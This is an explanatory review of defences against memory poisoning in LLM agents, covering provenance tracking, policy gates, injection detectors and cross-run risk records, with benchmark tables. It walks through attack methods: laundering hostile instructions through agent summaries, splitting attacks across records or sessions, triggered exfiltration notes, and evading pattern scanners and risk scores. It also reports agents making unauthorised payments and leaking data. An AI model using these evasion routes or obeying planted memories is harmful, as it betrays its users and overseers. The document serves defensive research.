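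Text patterns are easier to evade because an attacker can encode a secret, split it up or swap in lookalike characters, and a detector that doesn't first convert text to a standard form will miss it. Gudur calls the current rules "a first layer" and advises teams that face greater threats to add further detection. The project also planned an interface for custom detectors that a team could keep private. Keeping detectors private may slow an attacker down, but the automatic attacker that Ma and colleagues built for AutoDojo needed no feedback beyond whether each attempt had succeeded.

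Even the stronger checks protect only particular entries, so other text in memory could still mislead the agent. If the entry "identity.role" is protected, an attacker could still try to plant a sentence in the general notes that gives the user a different role. The model may read both, and the key check doesn't control which one it follows. Protected keys work best when ordinary software, such as a payment tool, reads its values directly from those entries. They are of little use for a plain chat history, where facts are scattered through messages and have no keys.

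Gudur's *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* also describes labeling each entry by source. User input gets the highest trust, the agent's own reasoning gets medium trust and tool output gets the lowest, and the policy can apply different rules to each level. As with the Containment Gap validator, a summary of a hostile email could still count as the agent's own reasoning.

### Versions and test counts

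The latest release is 0.4.0, dated 28 October 2026, according to the download statistics page *agent-memory-guard* on pepy.tech. The package's description now covers tool abuse, privilege escalation and excessive autonomy as well as memory poisoning. The benchmark figures above predate version 0.3.0, and PyPI (2026), the Python package index, dates version 0.2.2 to 3 May. The figures are still relevant to many users because 0.2.2 made up 48% of the past quarter's downloads and 0.4.0 only 5%, although 0.4.0 was available for only part of that quarter and the counts include automated downloads.

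The project's posts are inconsistent about how much testing it has done. Gudur's post mentions more than 200 payloads, but its table adds up to 152. The detection rates in that table imply that the guard caught 148 of them, or about 97%, yet the post gives overall recall as 92.5%, the figure from the 40-payload test. A later project post on GitHub, *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, reports 94.2% for version 0.3.0 with machine-learning detection switched on. This result must come from a different set of payloads, because no whole number of catches out of 40 or 152 rounds to 94.2%. The result from the 40-payload test, in which the guard caught 37, is the most useful because it comes with an explanation of every miss.

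Both posts call the test set AgentThreatBench, which is also the name of a benchmark in Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests that the UK AI Security Institute helps maintain. The version described in Inspect Evals' *AgentThreatBench* has 24 samples: ten on poisoned memory, six on sorting email and eight on customer support. It covers two of OWASP's ten risks and scores task completion separately from resistance to the attack. In the memory samples, the agent answers a question from a store that already contains hostile entries, and it passes the security test if its answer doesn't contain a marker planted by the attack.

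AgentThreatBench tests agents, not Agent Memory Guard, though a developer could run it with and without the guard to measure the guard's effect. Gudur claims that the benchmark's inclusion validates the threat model "at a national level", but inclusion is not evidence of how well the guard works. Gudur told Help Net Security that AgentThreatBench would later gain payloads written with knowledge of the published rules, which would be a much harder test.

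### Scanners against plausible falsehoods

Dash and colleagues did not test Agent Memory Guard, but their full results for four prompt-injection detectors give a better idea of how well content scanning can work. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 poisoning attempts and 2,997 harmless examples. They also retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning and tested them again. The detection rate below is the share of attacks flagged, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless examples flagged.

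| Detector | Model size (parameters) | Detection, original | False alarms, original | Detection, adapted | False alarms, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 86 million | 38.3% | 0.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 8 billion | 23.0% | 53.3% | – | – |
| CommandSans | 279 million | 52.3% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 70 billion | 67.7% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.7% |

DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as attacks. PromptArmor did best but still missed about a third of the attacks. It also needs a large language model for each check, which takes far more compute than matching a pattern.

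Dash and colleagues conclude that adaptation brought no meaningful improvement. That seems too harsh on CommandSans, whose false alarms fell by four-fifths while its detection rate rose. PIGuard's detection of attacks with no visible pattern also rose, from 18% to 47%, though it became slightly worse at spotting explicit commands. A single language model wrote the test cases from templates, so some of these gains may come from the detectors learning the benchmark's style. No detector caught half of the attacks without a visible pattern, before or after adaptation.

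One of these attacks is a document about office WiFi which states that re-entering a password at a certain help-desk address is standard procedure. The agent saves this as network policy. The statement looks ordinary unless the reader knows that the address belongs to an attacker. A 70-billion-parameter model usually failed to catch these attacks, so a fixed list of injection phrases is unlikely to catch them.

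Dash and colleagues argue that a guard should instead check each write against what the agent is authorised to store and which addresses it may contact. Agent Memory Guard's protected keys are a simple rule of this kind. A list of approved help-desk addresses would be another, and would catch the WiFi note without the guard having to assess its tone.

### Records that do harm together or later

A scanner that examines one entry at a time can also miss entries that do no harm until the agent combines them or meets a particular situation. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,227 cases with three levels of attack. A direct attack is a single false record, such as a claim that a company's production system has moved to an address the attacker controls. A combined attack spreads the claim over several records: the company has two systems, the new one is faster,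 and the new one is at that address. A triggered attack, such as a note to send a hidden copy of each month-end financial report to an outside address, stays inactive until a certain task comes up.

Gao and colleagues ran the cases on ten models with three kinds of memory and measured how often the agent gave the response the attacker wanted. The table shows the average rates with no defence and with five of the defences they tried.

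| Defence | Direct | Combined | Triggered | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Consistency check before storage | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model judges each write | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
| Retrieval weighted by source reliability | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
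| Several methods together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

The consistency check stopped nearly all direct attacks, but more than a fifth of the combined and triggered attacks still worked. Accuracy without an attack fell only from 94.4% to 93.7%, so the check seems to have discarded little that the agents needed. Accuracy fell to 61% with a filter that rejected statistically unusual text, so this measure can reveal serious overblocking.

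To find out whether the planted records really caused the harm, Gao and colleagues removed them from what the agent had retrieved and ran the task again. Between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers then became correct. For combined attacks, they also measured how much the records depended on one another. Let Δᵢ be the change in the answer after removing record i, and Δᵢⱼ the change after removing records i and j together. The interaction is

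Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

If the attack needs both records, removing either one stops it. When a complete change in the answer counts as 1, all three terms are then 1, and so is Ω. If the two records have separate effects that add up, Ω is zero. The measured Ω averaged 0.18, while removing the whole group changed the answer by 0.48. The records therefore worked partly in combination, but less completely than in the ideal case where the attack needs both.

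Gao and colleagues describe both combined and triggered attacks as a structural blind spot for checks made before storage, but their evidence is stronger for combined attacks. The language-model judge reduced the success rate of combined attacks by only 57%, compared with 75% for triggered attacks and 73% for direct ones. The rate for triggered attacks remained higher partly because they succeeded much more often to begin with. The financial report example also contains a visible clue, the outside address. A policy gate that restricted who could receive reports would stop the email even if the note stayed in memory.

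Combined attacks also require the agent to retrieve all the pieces at once. Averaged over the defences that check writes, 39% of these cases got their fragments into memory but failed because the agent did not retrieve them all. When it did, 84% of the cases produced the harmful result.

A second check when memory is read therefore makes sense. Giving less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval cut combined attacks from 52% to 17%, the largest reduction of any single method in the table, but did little against the other two kinds of attack. Agent Memory Guard also scans reads, but its published detectors look for suspicious features in individual entries, and each fragment of a combined attack can pass that test. Weighting by source requires a reliable record of where each entry came from, which guards such as MemLineage are designed to keep.

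## MemLineage, origin-bound authority and PerMIT: tracking where a memory came from

An agent that summarises an untrusted web page and saves the summary creates a note that looks like its own work. Security researchers call this laundering, because the rewriting removes the sign that the content came from outside. Three systems from 2026 try to prevent it by recording each memory's provenance, meaning where it came from and what it derives from. They check that record before a payment, an email or another sensitive action. MemLineage links each memory to the entries the model was reading when it wrote that memory. When the agent stores a memory, origin-bound authority determines what that memory may justify. PerMIT hides untrusted text from the planning model until a person or another model approves it.

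All three stopped every attack in their main tests. But they depend on correct labels, and in several of the tests the researchers supplied the labels themselves.

### How a summary hides its source

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes an agent that reads a web page while researching a task. The page contains an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up, and the agent saves this to memory in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent recalls its note and sends the customer list to the attacker.

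A store that records only the author will label this note "agent", as the Containment Gap validator would. A digital signature proves who wrote a record and that nobody has changed it since, but it would not help here because the agent did write the note.

Reading the text more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. A company might have a genuine rule to send its customer list to an off-site backup address, and the false rule could match it word for word apart from the address. Louck had a language model score memories from 0 to 100 for malice, on 81 laundered attacks and 27 legitimate actions. With a cut-off of 75, the model allowed every legitimate action, but 26% of the attacks succeeded. With a cut-off of 5, only 4% of the attacks succeeded, but the model blocked two-thirds of the legitimate actions. No cut-off stopped all the attacks without also blocking every legitimate action.

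*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem. When Qwen2.5-14B condensed hostile content into memories, attacks succeeded in 93% of synthetic cases. In a separate set of cases built from agent traces, 52% of attacks still succeeded with a content filter in place.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that if an agent stores a memory without its source, a later check can only examine the memory's surface text. The usual remedy is to record the source when the agent writes the memory, and to give a summary no more trust than its least trusted input. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes a version in which a merged entry also keeps all its parts' sources and their earliest expiry date.

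Recording where memories came from also helps with removing bad ones. In *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory manager for agents, the owner can revoke a source that turns out to be malicious, which invalidates every memory derived from it. For the invoice assistant, that would remove the false account number and anything based on it, while keeping the unrelated notes that a snapshot rollback would lose.

### MemLineage: labels that follow the text

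*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) records where each memory came from. Each record holds the memory's text, its writer, the time of writing, a trust level, and fingerprints of the source data and of the context at that time. It also lists the memory's parents, which are the entries in the model's context when it wrote this one, each with a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the result. The writer signs the whole record, so changing the trust level or any other part invalidates the signature.

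There are four trust levels: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones and 3 for external content. A new entry c takes the worst level among its influential parents:

trust(c) = max { trust(p) : p is a parent of c and w(p, c) > τ }.

Here w(p, c) is the weight of parent p, and τ is a threshold the developer sets. In the backup example, the web page has level 3. If its weight is above the threshold, the agent's summary also gets level 3, and so does any later note that draws on the summary, even if the agent mixes in something the user typed.

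Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any chain of summaries in which every link's weight is above the threshold. This follows almost directly from taking the maximum, so the protection depends on whether the weights are right. The simplest method gives everything in the context a weight of 1, which never underweights a recorded parent but also marks notes unrelated to the hostile page as untrusted.

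A second model can judge each parent's influence instead, which takes a model call per write. The label may then be lost after several links. For example, if the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 30% weaker than the one before, the kth link has weight 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹. With a threshold of 0.3, the third link (0.44) still passes the label on, but the fifth (0.22) does not. MemLineage then finds no influential parent and treats the note as trusted. A lower threshold is safer but taints more notes.

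When the agent uses its memory, the checks run in this order:

1. MemLineage verifies the signature and log entry of each recalled memory and drops any that fail.
2. It places the remaining memories in the context between markers that state their trust levels.
3. If the model proposes a sensitive call, such as a payment or an outgoing email, the gate finds the memories that the call's arguments mention and reads their markers. It does not rely on the model's account of what it used.
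4. The gate compares each important argument with a rule about which sources may supply it. For example, a payment's recipient may come from a trusted bill or a new request by the user, but not from an outside to-do list.
5. If the source is not authorised, the gate refuses the call, asks the user, removes the untrusted text and lets the model try again, or substitutes a trusted value.

The invoice assistant's note would carry the same external label as the email it came from, so the gate would not accept the note's account number for a payment. If the firm's supplier register counted as a trusted source, the gate could substitute the registered number and allow the payment.

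### Small trials and repeated denials

Much of the evidence for MemLineage comes from scripted tests with no live model. Without a defence, all three kinds of memory attack succeeded. Signatures alone stopped one, while MemLineage stopped all three and allowed all four harmless workflows. These results confirm that the rules work as designed when the system has a record of a memory's parents.

Ouyang and Hou also ran a two-session attack on hosted models. The agent first summarised an outside vendor's document, then recalled only the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the unauthorised call in 25% of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 20% of 10 trials. With MemLineage, neither model made the call. GPT-5.2 never made it, with or without a defence, so its runs can't show whether the guard works. The samples are small enough that the 95% intervals for GPT-5.3-Codex overlap,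 at 11–47% without MemLineage and 0–16% with it.

For AgentDojo, they placed the gate in front of the tools and ran six of the benchmark's banking pairs. They repeated the test with a deliberately permissive agent that trusts instructions in tool results.

| Setting | Attacks succeeded, normal agent | Tasks completed, normal agent | Attacks succeeded, permissive agent | Tasks completed, permissive agent |
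|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Signatures only | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Deny | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Strip and retry | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Authority repair | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

The results from the permissive agent are much better evidence of protection, because the normal agent fell for only one attack anyway. The differences in completed tasks are too small to rank the settings with confidence. The paper also reports four completed tasks for plain denial with the normal agent in its results section, but two in its discussion.

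Strip-and-retry and authority repair differ most clearly in repeated calls. With the normal agent, strip-and-retry averaged 5.17 denied calls per run because the model kept acting on the same hostile instruction. Authority repair averaged 0.33 denied calls and 0.33 repaired calls. Ouyang and Hou put a typical model call at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so five extra attempts could add between half a second and five seconds, plus the tokens each attempt uses. A guard's own checking time can therefore be a small part of its total overhead.

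Authority repair had a large advantage in this test because its trusted replacement values came from the benchmark's own answers. A real deployment would need an equivalent source, such as invoice records from the bank, or the gate could only refuse. In a scripted set of 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted context, repair and argument-level rules preserved nine, while a cruder gate that refused whenever untrusted text was present preserved none.

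MemLineage's own checks are quick. Writing an entry took a median of 214 microseconds, and verifying and labeling eight recalled entries took 718. An agent that made 100 writes and 100 such recalls would spend about 0.09 seconds on them. Proving that an entry is in the log takes longer as the log grows, from 16 microseconds with 16 entries to 299 with 256. That is more than 18 times as long for 16 times as many entries, although the paper describes the growth as logarithmic. If the measured pattern continued, a proof from a log of 10,000 entries would take about 12 milliseconds. The log also keeps a permanent entry for every deleted memory, so its storage only grows.

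### Origin-bound authority: deciding at the moment of writing

Louck argues that an attacker can break the link between a summary and its source, and proposes TMA-NM, a system that doesn't use weighted links. TMA-NM assigns each memory an origin based on the channel it arrived through, which can be the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or the outside world. It never infers the origin from the text. Outside content may inform an answer but can't justify a consequential action. The same limit applies to any summary of that content, and to a trusted tool's output if untrusted data went into the call.

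The design takes two principles from information-flow control, the study of how data with different levels of trust may mix:

- Robust declassification means that someone who controls only untrusted data cannot cause the system to give that data more authority.
- Transparent endorsement means that only a source that is already trusted on the matter can vouch for a piece of data. A web page that describes itself as "verified by Finance" gains nothing by it.

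Outside information is often true and useful, so TMA-NM allows an action based on it if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the important value. For example, if a supplier really has changed banks, the payment can go ahead when the firm's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service both give the new account number. Otherwise the user can give a single-use approval for that payment, account and amount, and changing any of these details cancels it.

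When Louck removed this route, the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. It is still unclear how often ordinary work provides two independent confirmations, and the user has to approve the action when it doesn't. The sources must also be independent of each other. Attacks succeeded 67% of the time when two compromised sources came from separate organisations, but never when they came from the same one, because the system counted them as a single source.

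Louck modeled the design in TLA⁺, a language for describing systems precisely, and used the TLC model checker to examine every state the model could reach. The checks showed that a gate that decides from content or from breakable links can always reach a state in which an attack succeeds, as can a system that doesn't record a memory's origin when it writes the memory. With the full set of rules, none of the 3,270 reachable states contained a violation.

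That model has only three memory slots and at most two sessions. TLC also verified that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one, and Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions. All these results assume that the origin labels are correct. If a developer listed the invoice assistant's mailbox search as a trusted tool, a stranger's email would have the authority to direct payments.

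Louck tested five approaches on eight models in the main benchmark. Laundered attacks used a summary, a trusted tool that repeated hostile text, or several untrusted sources that agreed with one another.

| Defence | Direct attacks succeeded | Laundered attacks succeeded | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% |
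| Links to sources | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The row for links to sources is probably unfair to MemLineage. Louck tested a stand-in whose link breaks when the agent summarises, whereas MemLineage by default links a new note to whatever the agent has just retrieved. The underlying criticism is still sound, because in Ouyang and Hou's own tests attacks got through the default settings when the system had no record of the untrusted parent, when that parent's weight was too low, and after a long chain of summaries. Stricter settings stopped all three, but the setting that blocks sensitive actions based on memories without a parent also blocked a legitimate instruction the user had saved directly.

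TMA-NM's own score of zero is less surprising given that the benchmark supplied its gate with the correct origins. A test with Mem0, a widely used memory system that rewrites what it stores, is more informative. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM, which kept its labels in a separate record. With or without TMA-NM, the system allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

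Louck measured 1.3 microseconds per gate decision, compared with about two seconds for a model that judges content. However, the gate depends on tracing each argument to the memory that supplied it. Some of the supporting tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value. TMA-NM also doesn't protect answers, so the invoice assistant could still tell the user the false account number.

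### PerMIT: keeping untrusted text out of the planner

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent into two models. One plans and calls tools but can't read untrusted memory. The other searches that memory but has no tools. When it finds something, the planner receives only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the content.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to a relative, and the number comes from a web page that also contains a hostile instruction. The planner places the handle in the body of the email and calls the email tool. Before the email goes out, a confirmation gate shows a reviewer the exact text behind the handle, its source and the user's request. The reviewer, who can be the user or another language model, can approve the text if it is the phone number or reject it if it is the hostile instruction. The planner never sees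 the instruction. PerMIT treats every tool result as untrusted, so it doesn't need a list of trusted tools.

Two theorems describe the protection. Action Integrity states that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value that the user approved for that tool. Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, r₁ and r₂, with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted content. Let D be everything the gate displays and every decision made there, and B the planner's behaviour. Then

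if D(r₁) = D(r₂), then B(r₁) = B(r₂).

So hostile content can change what the agent does only by changing what the gate displays or what the reviewer decides. This guarantee is broader than TMA-NM's, which covers actions but lets untrusted memories influence the agent's answers.

Jiang and colleagues used the proof checker Lean 4 to check both theorems for a single user and runs of any length. The theorems assume correct source labels, unchanged records and accurate displays. Action Integrity also assumes that an approval reflects what the user really wants, which a model acting as reviewer can't ensure. Approvals are reusable, so once the user has approved an account number for the payment tool, the agent can use it in later payments without asking again, whereas a TMA-NM approval covers a single payment.

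### What the defences cost in useful memory

Jiang and colleagues tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark in which a hostile email plants a memory meant to make the agent later send private data to an attacker. The table shows results for two of the models they tested. For the simpler defences, the agent's memory retrieved relevant passages from past sessions. "Average" is the mean score on seven sets of ordinary tasks. "Balanced" is the harmonic mean of the same scores, which is zero if the agent scores zero on any set.

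| Defence | Kimi-K2.5: average / balanced | Kimi-K2.5: attacks succeeded | GPT-5.4: average / balanced | GPT-5.4: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68 / 54 | 80% | 99 / 99 | 20% |
| User prompt only | 63 / 40 | 0% | 87 / 66 | 0% |
| No untrusted tools | 32 / 0 | 0% | 67 / 0 | 0% |
| Limit memory length | 56 / 44 | 10% | 83 / 82 | 30% |
| Provable policy | 48 / 0 | 0% | 67 / 0 | 0% |
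| LLM-Auditor | 68 / 55 | 0% | 92 / 91 | 0% |
| PerMIT, accepts everything | 91 / 90 | 10% | 89 / 86 | 0% |
| PerMIT, ideal reviewer | 91 / 90 | 0% | 89 / 86 | 0% |
| PerMIT, model reviews itself | 91 / 89 | 0% | 83 / 79 | 0% |

"User prompt only" stores only the user's messages. "No untrusted tools" stops the agent from saving memories after it has read outside content, and "limit memory length" cuts each entry to 80 characters. The provable policy marks a whole session as tainted once the agent reads outside content or recalls a tainted memory, then blocks every outgoing tool. LLM-Auditor uses a model to examine each recalled memory.

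Under the provable policy, GPT-5.4's average fell by a third, and the balanced score was zero for every model and memory type because the policy made at least one set of ordinary tasks impossible. The policy also failed to stop some attacks in other configurations. Jiang and colleagues traced these failures to a coding error in which the email search tool updated one record of taint but not the one that the outgoing tools checked.

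PerMIT kept far more of the agent's usefulness than the provable policy, but the table doesn't show that its gate was responsible for the security. Even when the gate accepted everything, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time on the four main models, so most attacks must have failed earlier, for example because the reading model returned clean text. PerMIT also searches memory differently, which probably explains why Kimi-K2.5 scored higher with PerMIT than with no defence. With GPT-5.4, LLM-Auditor was just as secure as PerMIT in this test and slightly more useful.

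Jiang and colleagues measure PerMIT's overhead by the number of reviews instead of in microseconds. Each automated review is another model call. For the three models with detailed counts, the gate ran about once per ordinary test. When the four main models reviewed their own calls, they wrongly rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate requests. Small separate reviewers wrongly rejected 8% to 32%.

### Sharing approvals across a community

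PerMIT can reduce this work by letting users share approvals. Once ten different users have approved an entry for a tool, later users can skip the review. If somebody rejects the entry, the system freezes its promotion and collects verdicts from up to 31 later users. It clears the entry after 20 acceptances or removes it after 12 rejections. In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing saved each user 2.36 approvals on average, or 38%.

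A false entry can gain community approval if every honest early reviewer misses it, or if it survives the panel. Let q be the chance that an honest reviewer catches it, N the number of approvals needed and f the number of fake accounts the attacker controls. The probability of promotion is then at most

(1 − q)ᴺ⁻ᶠ + P(the panel clears it).

With q = 0.6, N = 10 and f = 2, the risk per attempt is 0.9%, with 0.07% from the early reviewers and 0.83% from the panel. Requiring more early approvals would barely reduce it, since most of the risk comes from the panel.

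Reviewers who make the same mistakes increase the risk, so Jiang and colleagues recommend a mix of models and users. Yet each community in their live test used a single family of models. None of the 12 false entries they submitted gained community approval, which is compatible with a true approval rate as high as 22%. Access to the approved knowledge raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on customer-support tasks for a telecoms company from 0.65 to 0.80. Sharing everything raised it to 0.88, so filtering lost some of the benefit. Lean did not check any of the results on community trust.

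### Memory reads that leave no trace

Looking for poisoning in an agent's existing logs would take less work than labeling every memory. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows that detection this way depends on whether the logs include memory reads. If the agent can get a planted address only by calling a recall tool, the log of a successful attack must show a recall before the email or shared document that leaks the data. That held in all 289 successful attacks in the main comparison. If the framework inserts memories into the context automatically, there may be no tool call to log. In one pair of tests on GPT-4.1, the recall pattern appeared in all 39 attacks that used a recall tool and in none of the 57 that used automatic insertion.

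Developers can remove this blind spot by logging the framework's own retrievals, which existing monitoring standards support. But even a complete log shows only that a recall came before an email, not whether the email used what the agent recalled. Leong found the same pattern in 25% to 58% of harmless sessions across 13 models, so if 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of alerts based on it would be real. The current version of the paper withdraws an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter.

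MemLineage avoids this guesswork by labeling the memories themselves, but it adds the labels when its retrieval hook runs, so every read has to go through that hook. An agent such as Hermes, which loads its memory automatically, might bypass it. The memories would then reach the model without labels, and the gate would have no basis for refusing a payment that relied on them.

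## LoopHarness: memory checks and risk records that last across runs

Some agents work unsupervised toward a goal set by a person. They find a job, do it, save notes and move on to the next, perhaps hundreds of times. Most guards treat each job as a separate run and discard their warnings and tightened permissions when it ends. The agent's memory persists, so a hostile note can remain there after the warnings it triggered are gone.

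*Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proposes LoopHarness, which maintains memory checks and a risk record across all the runs in a session. In the main test, 0.1% of attacks succeeded with LoopHarness, compared with 88.4% to 97.6% with five simpler setups. The agent completed 96.9% of clean tasks with LoopHarness. However, each attack in that test broke a rule that LoopHarness was designed to enforce. The risk record also gives attackers a new way to stop the agent from working.

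### Warnings that expire before the memory does

LoopHarness wraps around an existing guard, SafeHarness (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which is built into the agent's own harness. SafeHarness filters incoming text, reviews each proposed tool call, limits the agent's privileges and can roll back a run after an attack. After detecting repeated violations, it reviews calls more strictly and withdraws tools, but the next run starts with the original settings again.

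*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how hostile content survives in memory, reusable skills and session summaries, using 328 cases and seven agent harnesses. In matched comparisons, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time when the chain was complete, from the hostile input to a later harmless request that triggered the attack. Removing any critical link cut the success rate to 2.5% or less. A guard therefore has several chances to break the chain, but they can come in different runs.

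An attacker can also split hostile instructions into innocent-looking fragments and spread them over more than 50 sessions, as *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) describes. The abstract of *Safety Does Not Compose* originally claimed that no guard limited to one run could tell such attacks from normal work. The current version proves only that a guard must raise the alarm equally often in an attack and in a harmless session if everything it sees, including recalled memory, has the same statistical pattern in both. A guard that caught 90% of those attacks would also flag 90% of the matching harmless sessions.

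That condition is strict, because a guard may see all the fragments together when the agent recalls them. Wu and colleagues don't claim that their split attack meets it. When the condition does hold, a better detector won't help, but a record from outside the run might, such as a note that someone had already rejected the same job.

### Small risks over many runs

Suppose a guard has a probability e of failing in each run, and the failures are independent. The probability of at least one failure in N runs is

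1 − (1 − e)ᴺ.

With e = 0.05 and N = 14, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51. A guard that works 95% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 runs. Over 50 runs, the probability of at least one failure is 92%.

Independence means that every run gives the attacker the same 5% chance, whatever happened before. Wu and colleagues point out that this is wrong for a fixed rule, which blocks the same attempt every time. The formula still gives a minimum without independence if the chance of failure in each run is at least e, whatever happened in earlier runs.

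Tests with repeated attempts at the same task show how far off the formula can be. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 web-browsing tasks, with the attacker revising the attack after each failure. The first column of figures below shows the average over all attempts for Fable and the success rate of the original attack for the other two.

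| Model | Single-attempt success | Attempts allowed | Tasks broken, if independent | Tasks actually broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, with injection probes | 2.05% | 200 | 98% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65% |

The formula overestimates failures when attacks succeed mainly on a few weak tasks, and underestimates them when the attacker learns from each attempt, as apparently happened with GPT-5.5.

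LoopHarness's own tests don't show steady compounding either. With SafeHarness alone, attacks in one set of tests succeeded in 2.9% of five-run sessions, 6.2% of ten-run sessions and 6.2% of 20-run sessions. A constant risk per run, estimated from the five-run sessions, would have given about 11% for 20 runs. However, *Remembering More* found that agents broke rules more often as their memories filled up, so the risk per run can also rise. The formula is a good reason to test guards over many runs, but it doesn't predict the results well.

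### What happens in one run

LoopHarness has five parts: a memory-integrity guard, an intake monitor, an arbiter, a risk score and a governor. They work in this order:

1. The memory-integrity guard re-verifies the stored memory and the risk counters.
2. The intake monitor decides which new jobs may enter. It refuses jobs outside the goal's permitted scope and jobs that claim more trust than their channel can vouch for. It also refuses a previously rejected job unless somebody has authorised it since the rejection.
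3. The governor blocks a job if the risk score has reached that job's limit. Otherwise SafeHarness runs it, with only the tools that the current score allows.
4. The arbiter compares the claimed outcome with the record of tool calls. It applies fixed rules, then makes at most one call to a checking model, which should differ from the model that did the work. If it detects an attack, the session stops.
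5. If the arbiter accepts the outcome, the memory guard saves a summary.
6. LoopHarness updates the risk score, and the governor decides whether to continue or to halt and alert the operator.

### A log that reveals tampering

The memory guard stores memory as an append-only log, meaning that the agent can add entries but not edit old ones. Each entry gets a tag computed with HMAC, a standard keyed hash:

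hⱼ = HMACₖ(j, eⱼ, hⱼ₋₁).

Here eⱼ is the jth entry, k is a secret key and hⱼ₋₁ is the previous entry's tag. Each tag depends on the one before it, so the tags form a chain.

Suppose the invoice assistant has three entries, and an attacker who can write to the disk changes the account number in the second one from 4471 to 9023. At the start of the next run, the guard recomputes the chain:

| Entry | Text now on disk | Stored tag | Recomputed tag |
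|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay suppliers from the main account | h₁ | h₁ |
| 2 | Supplier's account ends in 9023 | h₂ | h₂′, which does not match |
| 3 | Tax return due on 7 May | h₃ | h₃′, which does not match |

To hide the change, the attacker would have to compute a new tag for entry 2 and then one for entry 3, because entry 3's tag depends on entry 2's. Computing either tag requires the key.

Swapping entries also breaks the chain, because each tag includes the entry's position. If an attacker deletes the last entry, the first two still form a valid chain. LoopHarness therefore saves a checkpoint after each run, which authenticates the log's length, its latest tag and the risk counters. The guard detects a log that is shorter than the length recorded in the checkpoint. An attacker can still remove entries added since the last checkpoint without detection.

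If the guard finds tampering at the start of a session, it restores memory from the last checkpoint that passes verification, or halts if there is none. The rollback does not reset the risk counters, so an attacker can't use it to clear the risk record.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar chained log against five kinds of tampering, including deletion and reordering, and the log detected all 500 attempts. *SMSR* (2026) describes a simpler design that gives each memory its own keyed tag. These tags also expose altered text, but on their own they would not reveal a missing entry.

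### Authentic records of false statements

Like any fingerprint, the chain shows only that a note has not changed since the agent saved it. A false account number saved from an email would pass every check, so a different guard has to keep it out of the model's context.

LoopHarness gives each memory entry a trust level, which the guard can lower automatically but can raise only with a signed authorization. If the agent tries to save a low-trust note again as trusted policy, the guard flags the attempt and keeps the lower level. At the start of each run, the guard also checks successive entries with the same key for unsigned increases in trust, which catches increases written directly to disk.

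The guard then puts only a limited number of recent, trusted entries back into the context. It leaves out all summaries of earlier runs, whereas MemLineage would keep a summary of untrusted text but mark it as untrusted.

If the email has low trust, these rules should keep the false account number away from the model. They would also block any accurate information from the same mailbox. Wu and colleagues don't measure this loss, and they built their test sessions from separate benchmark tasks, so the agent probably didn't need its memory much. A similar restriction, storing only the user's own messages, made agents less useful in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

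### Waiting out a fading risk score

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes a risk score that builds up over a single conversation. LoopHarness carries its score from one run to the next:

Ξᵢ = max(rᵢ, γᵢ Ξᵢ₋₁).

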